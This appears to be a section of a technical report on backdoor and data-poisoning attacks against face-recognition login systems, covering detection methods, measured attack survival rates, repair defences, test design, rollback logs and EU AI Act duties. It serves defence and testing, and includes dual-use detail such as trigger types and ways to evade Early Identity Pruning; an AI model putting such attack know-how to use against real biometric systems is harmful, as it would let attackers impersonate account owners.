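Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, looked for backdoors in a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They trained 30 clean FaceNet networks on the same data and used 18 of them to model normal weights. To do this, they took the weights from one of the last layers, compressed them into fewer numbers, and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the result. A network is suspicious if its weights are improbable under this mixture.

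The method perfectly separated 22 backdoored networks from the other 12 clean ones. But with only 12 clean networks, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 22%. The test also favoured the method, because every network started from the same published weights and further training changed only the last layers. The comparison therefore examined a layer that the backdoor was almost certain to affect. A network from a supplier could differ from the clean ones in any layer without having a backdoor.

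This method also needs the clean part of the training data and enough computing power to train many reference networks. An operator who has both could train their own network instead of using the supplier's.

### Running two networks side by side

The later method by Unnervik and colleagues needs only the embeddings from two networks. Different networks represent the same face with different numbers, but a simple formula can translate approximately between them. If *e*₁ is the first network's embedding, the translated version is

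*ê* = *We*₁ + *c*,

where the software learns the table of numbers *W* and the list *c* from unlabelled photographs of faces. About 13,000 photographs were enough, and the training took seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

For each new face, the system calculates the cosine similarity between *ê* and the second network's embedding *e*₂. The two should be similar for an ordinary face. If a trigger activates a backdoor in one network, that network produces an embedding close to the victim's while the other still produces one close to the attacker's, so the similarity falls. The system raises an alarm when the similarity is below a chosen threshold.

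The team tested 29 FaceNet networks, each with a backdoor triggered by a digital pattern added to one person's face. They paired these with clean FaceNet networks, a downloaded InsightFace network, and each other. The table gives the range across all combinations at three thresholds.

| Genuine images flagged | Triggered images missed when a network has a backdoor | Images with the same pattern flagged when both networks are clean |
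|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14–91% | 0% |
| 1% | 1–49% | 0–4% |
| 5% | 0–13% | 13–31% |

At the 5% setting, someone who logs in 20 times a month would set off about one false alarm a month. At 1%, they would set off one every five months, but the system would miss 22% of triggered images on average. The last column shows that an unusual pattern can make even clean networks disagree, probably because it hides part of the face. An alarm about someone with a new accessory is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

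In the original tests, this method worked even when both FaceNet networks had backdoors, provided the backdoors were different. It missed only 2% to 4% of triggered images at the 5% setting. These results don't support Le Roux and colleagues' description of the method as needing at least one network that is known to be clean. The method would fail if both networks had the same backdoor, which could happen if their suppliers had trained them on the same poisoned collection from the web. The operator should therefore choose networks with different training data as well as different suppliers.

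The alarm also doesn't show which network is at fault. A third network could make that clear, but each extra network increases the computation needed for every login.

The false alarms matter less at enrolment, because each user enrols only once. In the insider attack that Le Roux and colleagues study, an accomplice has to enrol while wearing the trigger. Comparing the two networks at that point would mean asking users to retake about one in 20 genuine photographs. Unnervik and colleagues tested backdoors that work for one attacker, so the detection rate for the insider attack is still unknown.

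An operator who runs two networks could also keep a template for each and require both to accept the face. If each rejected 0.21% of genuine comparisons, as the best networks did on police photographs, the two together would reject at most 0.42%. A backdoor in one network would then work only if the other network also accepted the attacker as the victim. Some patterns can cause this even when the other network is clean.

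### One poisoned component in a complete system

Le Roux and colleagues built 20 face recognition systems from two face detectors, two liveness checks and five recognition networks. They poisoned one component at a time and measured how often the attack got through the whole system. In the January 2026 version of their study, they define the survival rate as

*D* × *L* × *M*.

*D* measures how reliably the face detector finds faces with the trigger. *L* is the share of those faces that the liveness check passes as live, and *M* is the share of pairs of different people that the recognition network then wrongly matches. The test set had 4,096 photographs of 256 people, half showing live faces and half showing spoofs such as printed photographs.

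The poisoned components looked normal when tested alone. Every poisoned liveness check accepted at least 99.9% of spoofs that carried the trigger, while its equal error rate on ordinary inputs stayed within about one percentage point of the clean version's. The same backdoors had very different results in complete systems. The table shows examples that combine each liveness check with the MobileNetV1 face detector and the MobileFaceNet recognition network.

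| Poisoned component | Trigger | Survival with AENet liveness check | Survival with MobileNetV2 liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, misplaces landmarks | Wave pattern | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Face detector, finds faces that aren't there | Wave pattern | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 1.2% | 2.1% |
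| Recognition network | Wave pattern | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Recognition network | Small patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| None | Patterned mask | 23.6% | 26.0% |

In the first row, the poisoned face detector puts the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment step distorts the face. AENet passed 97.6% of these distorted faces as live, but MobileNetV2 passed only 1.6%. The recognition network was clean, yet in the system with AENet it matched 98.3% of pairs of different people, probably because it had never learned to distinguish faces distorted this way. A second recognition network would have the same problem if it shared the poisoned detector, so it needs its own detector and alignment.

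A clean recognition network can also confuse two people who wear the same conspicuous pattern. With a poisoned AENet and the wave pattern, MobileFaceNet wrongly matched different people 89.6% of the time, while another clean network, IRSE50, did so 21.0% of the time. Replacing MobileFaceNet with IRSE50 cut the survival rate from 82.5% to 19.3%. Some of the risk the study measures therefore comes from the recognition network's weakness to patterns. An operator can test for this weakness without knowing whether any component has a backdoor.

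The survival rates might be lower in a real login system. Even with small patches that had little effect on it, MobileFaceNet wrongly matched different people about 3% of the time, which suggests that its threshold was much looser than one that meets NIST's required rate of one in 10,000. The formula also counts the liveness check once, although both the insider's enrolment and the attacker's login have to pass it. If the two checks were independent, the 19.8% in the table would fall to about 4%, but an insider can keep trying until an enrolment succeeds.

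Le Roux and colleagues also tested some triggers in front of a real camera. A printed pattern that made the face detector find false faces had a survival rate above 95%. A beige sticky note, used as the trigger for a poisoned recognition network, worked about 70% of the time when both pictures were taken on the same day and about 20% when they were taken on different days. The note could fail if a hand covered two of its edges or someone drew on it.

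### The safeguards that the study recommends

For recognition networks, Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and limiting the number of images per person. Their small-patch backdoor still worked when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned (about one image in every two batches of 1,024). It failed at 0.01% (about one in every ten batches), apparently because the poisoned images were too infrequent for the network to retain the trigger.

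They also tested a new defence called Early Identity Pruning. In their experiments, networks learned to recognise poisoned identities faster than genuine ones. Every 500 batches, the defence therefore removes the person the network currently recognises best, until it has removed ten people. This stopped the backdoor in all five network designs, with no significant loss of accuracy. An attacker might evade it by spreading the poisoned images over more than ten people or by choosing a trigger that is harder to learn. The published pseudocode contradicts the description by selecting the person with the *lowest* accuracy, so anyone who copies it would remove the wrong people.

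An operator who buys a finished network can only ask the supplier to take these measures. A quality check on incoming faces is easier to add, but in a preliminary test it let through 70% to 90% of the images with triggers.

For liveness checks, Le Roux and colleagues recommend existing defences for classifiers. These fit better here because a liveness check does have fixed classes, live and spoof. Neural Cleanse still wouldn't work, though. It flags a class if the size of its pattern is more than two scaled deviations from the median:

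|size − median| / (1.4826 × median deviation) > 2.

With only two classes, both patterns are equally far from the median, so the result is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

### A poisoned liveness check with sound matching

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes a less visible way to poison a liveness check. The attack alters photographs of living faces so that they look almost the same but carry features of one chosen spoof, a face displayed on a screen. A liveness check trained on these photographs could mistake that spoof for a living person.

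On one collection of videos, the chosen spoof passed every time once the team had poisoned 50% or 60% of the data, depending on the liveness check. On a second collection, these nearly invisible changes succeeded at most 43% of the time, with 80% of the data poisoned. A dishonest supplier could replace half of a training set, though few outsiders could. Le Roux and colleagues needed to poison only 10% of the data when they used visible triggers.

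The paper describes the effect on ordinary accuracy as small, but this wasn't true in every case. In one of the two tests where the spoof always passed, the average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%. In the other, it fell from 2.56% to 1.98%. Someone who had trained a clean version first would notice the increase, but a buyer has no clean version to compare against.

The recognition network checks whose face is in the image, so even a perfect one should accept a printed photograph of the owner. The system depends entirely on the liveness check to reject the photograph.

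The survival rates reported by Le Roux and colleagues understate this risk because they count matches between different people. With a poisoned AENet, the small patch had a survival rate of only 1.2%, mainly because the recognition network still distinguished the two people. But about 43% of spoofs with the patch passed both the face detector and the liveness check. If they had been photographs of the account's owner, the recognition network would probably have accepted nearly all of them. With a poisoned MobileNetV2, about 73% passed both.

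An operator can reduce this risk by adding a second liveness check that uses a different sensor, such as an infrared or depth camera, and different training data. An attacker holding up a photograph on a screen would then have to fool both checks.

### What fine-tuning and pruning can remove

An operator who can change the network's weights might try to repair it by fine-tuning, which continues the training on trusted images, or by pruning, which removes some of the network's units. Both methods can leave a backdoor in place.

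Many units calculate something like

*h* = max(0, *w*·*x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input from the previous layer and *w* and *b* are learned. Suppose that the trigger activates a unit that stays at zero for every ordinary face. Fine-tuning on ordinary faces then produces a gradient of zero for this unit, so the training images give it no reason to change. Pruning can remove the unit without any loss of accuracy.

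If the backdoor uses units that also process ordinary faces, pruning them makes the network worse at recognising people. Fine-tuning can change these units, but the changes tend to be small because the network already handles ordinary faces well. Training on correctly labelled pictures of many people wearing the trigger would be more effective, because it teaches the network to identify people correctly despite the trigger. However, the operator needs to know the trigger or have a good guess from a trigger search.

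*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that is inactive until the buyer adapts the network to a new task. The buyer does this without changing the network, by learning a border of pixels to put around each image. The backdoor works only when both the border and the trigger are present. The experiments used general images, such as animals, vehicles and satellite pictures, and did not test face authentication.

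An operator who tested only the network as delivered would have missed the backdoor. Before adaptation, the clean and poisoned versions of each network had the same error rate on the original task for images with the trigger. After adaptation, one poisoned network assigned 98.66% of these images to the attacker's chosen class, compared with 12.44% for a clean network.

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences and concluded that they are largely ineffective. Three were detection methods, which they ran on six networks after adaptation. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six networks as clean, and MNTD flagged two. Testing after adaptation is therefore necessary for this kind of backdoor, but an automatic detector may still miss it.

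The other three defences were repairs, with mixed results:

- NAD, which combines fine-tuning with imitation of a fine-tuned copy, left the attack's success rate at 99.10% on one network and reduced accuracy on the new task from 91.04% to 81.72%. The team fine-tuned on images from the original task, where the backdoor is inactive, so the training had little reason to remove it.
- CLP, a pruning method, removed the backdoor. Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. But a clean network of the same design reached only 54.10%, so the pruning mostly removed an advantage that the attacker's extra training had provided.
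- D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and reduced accuracy to 13.94%.

*NNoculation* (2020) reports better results from a defence that keeps learning after deployment. The defence reconstructs triggers from attacks seen in use, and it cut the success rate of those attacks to 0–3% with little loss of accuracy. However, some attackers may get in before the system has learned their trigger. For a face login, repairing the recognition network would also mean rebuilding every template, as retraining does.

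### Testing the adapted and assembled system

The attack using the poisoned face detector succeeded 93.4% of the time with one liveness check and 0.9% with another, so testing the detector alone could not have measured the risk correctly. The BadBone backdoor appeared only after the buyer had adapted the network. An operator should therefore test the exact combination of components that users will log in with, after all adaptation, including fine-tuning, and repeat the test whenever any component changes.

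A basic test for triggers needs only volunteers and accessories. If 20 volunteers each enrol and log in wearing the same glasses, they form 190 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, we would expect about 0.02 chance matches among these pairs, so even one match is worth investigating. Repeating the test on a separately sourced system would help show whether the glasses also confuse clean networks. The volunteers should also hold up printed photographs and screens with the accessories added, to test the liveness check.

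The test should include some enrolment and login pictures taken on the same day. The sticky-note trigger worked far more often with same-day pictures, so a test that used only pictures from different days could miss a weak trigger.

These tests can only find triggers that resemble the accessories in the box. They would also miss a backdoor that responds to one attacker's face, unless that person volunteered for the tests. An operator who needs protection against such an attacker has to run a second, independently trained network at every login.

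## Testing whether the defences work, and what regulation requires

Trigger tests on an assembled login system cover only one kind of poisoning. To find out whether the defences work together, an operator has to attack a copy of the system at every point where images enter, with enough victims for a reliable result. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning as a threat but does not require most face login systems to guard against it.

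### Describing the attacker

The operator should first write down what the attacker can access, what they know and how many attempts they get. For example, the attacker might be able to replace up to five of ten enrolment photographs, know the recognition network but not the acceptance threshold, and have three login attempts.

The description should also say whether the attacker has an accomplice, as in the insider attack that Le Roux and colleagues tested. They also studied "Master Face" backdoors, which would match users who had enrolled normally, and confirmed that these backdoors have limitations. A web service that anyone can join should consider insiders, though an office that enrols only vetted staff might decide to ignore them.

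Test results also depend on how success is defined. Lovisotto and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's images. An attacker with a 20% acceptance rate would fail that test but would have about a 49% chance of getting in within three independent attempts.

### Running the test

The tester divides the volunteers into three groups, one for training any detectors, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Both the attackers and the victims in the final test should be people who are not in the other two groups, and close relatives should stay in the same group. A tester who uses public photographs of celebrities should also check that the recognition network was not trained on photographs of the same people.

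Before any attack, the tester measures false accepts, false rejects and false alarms, and how often the system already accepts each attacker as the victim. If an attacker gets in 3% of the time before poisoning and 4% afterwards, the poisoning added only one percentage point.

The tester then attacks each entry point separately:

| Entry point | What the tester does | What to record besides attacker acceptance |
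|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Replaces some photographs with those of strangers and lookalikes | Whether the check stops the enrolment, and what a wrongly flagged user has to do |
| Template updates | Presents disguised attackers, with genuine logins in between | How many poisoned images enter before an alarm |
| Threshold data | Adds or relabels images | How far the threshold moves |
| Recognition network | Trains a copy with a backdoor | Whether the operator's checks find it |
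| Face detector or liveness check | Swaps in a poisoned version | Whether a photograph of the owner passes the whole system |
| Stored templates | Replaces one user's template with another's | Whether the system refuses to load it |

The enrolment test should also cover users who enrol again. Cole and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject photographs when users update their facial images, as well as when they first register.

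Each attack needs a second run with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, it was too weak to test the defence.

Next, the tester repeats the attacks with an adaptive attacker. This role should go to people who didn't build the defence but have full access to its design and settings. They should look for images that both evade the defence and advance the attack, and also try slower attacks that spread the images over many logins. The operator should record what they tried and for how long, since an attack may have failed only because they ran out of time.

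The final report should give false accepts, false rejects, attacker acceptance and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a large change in any of them. It should also show how attacker acceptance varies between victims. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts on each of 100 victims and the system accepts 5% overall. It might have accepted one attempt on every victim, or every attempt on five victims and none on the rest. In the second case, the operator needs to find out what those five have in common.

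### How many trials are enough

A test in which no attack succeeds does not establish a success rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With no successes in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further successes, to get back to 1%.

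Ordinary false accept tests can produce many trials from relatively few people. For example, 245 people form nearly 30,000 pairs, though the pairs are not fully independent. In a poisoning test, each trial also requires a newly poisoned template, so the tester can't get more trials just by comparing more faces.

Many attempts on one victim are not independent trials. They all use the same poisoned template, and some faces are easier to attack than others. If the attacker gets in on the first attempt, the next 29 will probably succeed too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts on the same victim are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With *m* attempts on each victim and *N* in total, the test is worth roughly

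*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The table shows the resulting upper limits when none of 300 attempts succeeds.

| How the 300 attempts are divided | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 victims, 1 attempt each | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 victims, 10 attempts each | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 victims, 30 attempts each | 1.0% | 3.8% | 14% | 26% |

A tester who sees no successes cannot estimate ρ from the results, so it is safest to count victims instead of attempts. Using one attacker against many victims causes the same problem, because that attacker's face may be unusually easy or hard to pass off as someone else's. Cole and colleagues avoided this by having each attacker target only one victim.

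Fitting a user model takes little time, so a tester can poison 300 of them. An adaptive attack that needs hours of work for each victim might be practical on only 30. Even if all 30 attacks fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 9.5%. Tests of the recognition network are harder still, because each independent trial needs a separately trained network with its own trigger. Thousands of logins to one backdoored network provide little evidence about another. If a check found the backdoors in all ten networks tested, it could still miss up to 26% of similar ones at the same confidence level.

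### How the main studies were designed

The table compares six studies whose results appear in earlier sections. "Simulated" means the researchers placed images or embeddings directly in the data instead of getting them through a camera or network connection.

| Study | People or systems tested | What the attacker knows | Injection | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | About 67 and 53 victims in two collections, and 1 in a commercial app | Nothing about the server | Simulated, but through the camera in the app | Argued, not tested |
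| Garofalo, one-class experiment | 1 owner and 45 strangers | Training images, network outputs and settings | Simulated | Yes, knows the error tolerance |
| Biggio and colleagues (2012) | 40 people | The whole system | Simulated | Yes, knows the update threshold |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 1,000 pairs from 200 attackers and 200 victims | The update rule, with or without the network | Simulated | Not against the angle check |
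| Chen and colleagues | 5 people wearing real glasses in the physical test | Nothing about the model or its other training images | Simulated | No |
| Le Roux and colleagues | 20 systems and 256 people | Depends on the attack, but can poison part of one component's training data | Simulated, with some triggers also tried on camera | No |

The adaptive attackers in these studies knew a setting, such as the error tolerance or the update threshold, but none tried to evade a detector built to catch poisoning. An operator who wants to rely on DEFEAT or the angle check would first have to test it against attackers who try to evade it.

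The number of victims also limits what each study can establish. Even if a detector caught the attacks on all 67 victims in Cole and colleagues' larger group, its true miss rate could be as high as 4.4%. Garofalo's results come from only one owner, so they cannot show how much the damage varies between owners. Lovisotto and colleagues used each victim about five times on average, so their 1,000 pairs provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would, though probably more than 200 would.

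Le Roux and colleagues poisoned one component at a time to find out whether one was enough to compromise the system. An operator who buys the face detector, liveness check and recognition network from the same supplier should also test the system with two of them poisoned.

### Keeping a log that can undo an attack

Some attacks will succeed despite testing, and the operator then has to work out which images entered the template and when. For every change to a template, the log should contain:

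- the time, the device and the route, such as enrolment, automatic update or update after a PIN
- the new embedding, and any embedding that it replaced
- the version of the recognition network, the match score and the threshold in force
- the results of the liveness check and any poisoning checks
- the identity of any member of staff who approved the change.

The operator should also save earlier versions of the template and store the log where someone who can edit templates cannot alter it. Otherwise an attacker with administrator rights could plant a template and erase the evidence.

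If a template stores the average *c* of *n* + 1 embeddings and one of them, *x*, turns out to be poisoned, the operator can remove it by calculating

((*n* + 1)*c* − *x*)/*n*.

Undoing the change requires a record of *x*, so a system that keeps only the average can't do it. Removing one image may not be enough, because that image may have moved the template and led the system to accept later images it would otherwise have rejected.

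A safer method is to restore the last template the operator trusts and replay the later updates. If the fourth of 20 updates was the first poisoned one, the operator restores the template from after the third. The system then repeats the matching and poisoning checks on the remaining 16 updates in order and applies only those that pass. An attacker's image that relied on the poisoned update having shifted the template should now fail.

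If no version of the template is trustworthy, the owner has to enrol again, preferably under supervision. During the investigation, the operator should stop automatic updates, end any open sessions and require another login method. It should also review every login since the first poisoned image, because restoring the template does not reverse a payment or recover stolen data.

### The privacy cost of keeping images

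Embeddings are enough for a rollback, but a person can't tell from them whose face they came from. Cole and colleagues note that users of services that keep only face features also find it hard to check what they have enrolled. Storing images solves both problems and lets the operator rebuild templates after changing the recognition network.

Storage space is not the main obstacle. An embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes about 2 kilobytes. The recognition networks that Le Roux and colleagues tested take colour images of 112 by 112 pixels, which are about 38 kilobytes each uncompressed. A user with 20 updates a month would add about half a megabyte of embeddings a year, or 9 megabytes of images.

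The greater drawback of keeping images is that a thief can use them with any face recognition system, and the owner cannot change their face. One compromise is to keep encrypted images for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and only embeddings after that. The operator could still remove an older poisoned embedding but could no longer see who was in the picture.

Cole and colleagues suggest that an outside security company could screen enrolments using only embeddings and statistics, which would keep the photographs private. In their test, this screening added about 0.1% to the response time. The embeddings still identify people, however, and need protection. Recital 54 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes biometric data as a special category of personal data.

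A 2026 amendment to the Act allows companies, in exceptional cases, to process such data to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must restrict access to the data, record why they needed to process it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not mention poisoning, so an operator who keeps images to investigate attacks needs another legal basis. The same conditions would still be sensible for a poisoning log.

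### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*), high-risk AI systems must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This covers both poisoned photographs and a poisoned network from a supplier. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test.

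The article also calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it. This duty covers data poisoning, because Article 15 treats it as a cybersecurity matter. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, examines the difficulty of applying these provisions and aims to inform future standards and measurement methods.

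Systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. Updating a face template with accepted images creates such a feedback loop, although the rule is about bias and does not mention attackers.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes remote biometric identification but excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* quotes the definition of verification, which is one-to-one and includes authentication. A one-to-one face login is therefore not high-risk under this entry.

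The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives phone unlocking, bank logins and access to secure offices as examples outside the high-risk entry. Some one-to-many systems are also outside it, such as a corridor that recognises registered visitors as they walk through, because those visitors take part actively. The entry covers searching security camera footage for a person without their involvement, so an operator who reused a login network for that purpose would have a high-risk system.

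A face login could also be high-risk if, for instance, it is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe this case, but state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

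### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to any system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

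High-risk systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a recognition network counts as a significant change, so an operator who plans to retrain one should get legal advice.

The regulation also allows a high-risk system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A provider that buys a finished network could use this agreement to ask for training data records or for access to run backdoor tests. Suppliers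 of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models.

### Biometric standards and NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives testers a common vocabulary for the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It covers poisoning and possible defences in detail, but it is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. NIST's separate rules for digital identity limit the false match rate, but that rate is a poor test for poisoning.

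The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 explains how to measure and report ordinary biometric errors. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests with spoofs such as printed photographs and masks. The FIDO Alliance's certification programme tests both error rates and resistance to spoofs. A system can pass all these tests with clean templates and still accept an attacker after someone poisons the templates.

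| Rule or standard | Accuracy | Liveness | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems only) | Must be appropriate and declared | Not named | Measures where appropriate, but no set test |
| NIST's taxonomy | No test | No test | Describes attacks and defences, but no set test |
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Test method | No test | No test |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Only errors caused by the liveness check | Test method | No test |
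| FIDO certification | Required test | Required test | No test |

An organisation buying a face login system can use its contract to fill this gap. The contract could require the supplier to attack the complete system as described above, with at least 300 victims for each attack on enrolment and updates, and to hand over the results for each victim. It should also require a new test whenever the supplier changes the network, the update rule or the threshold.
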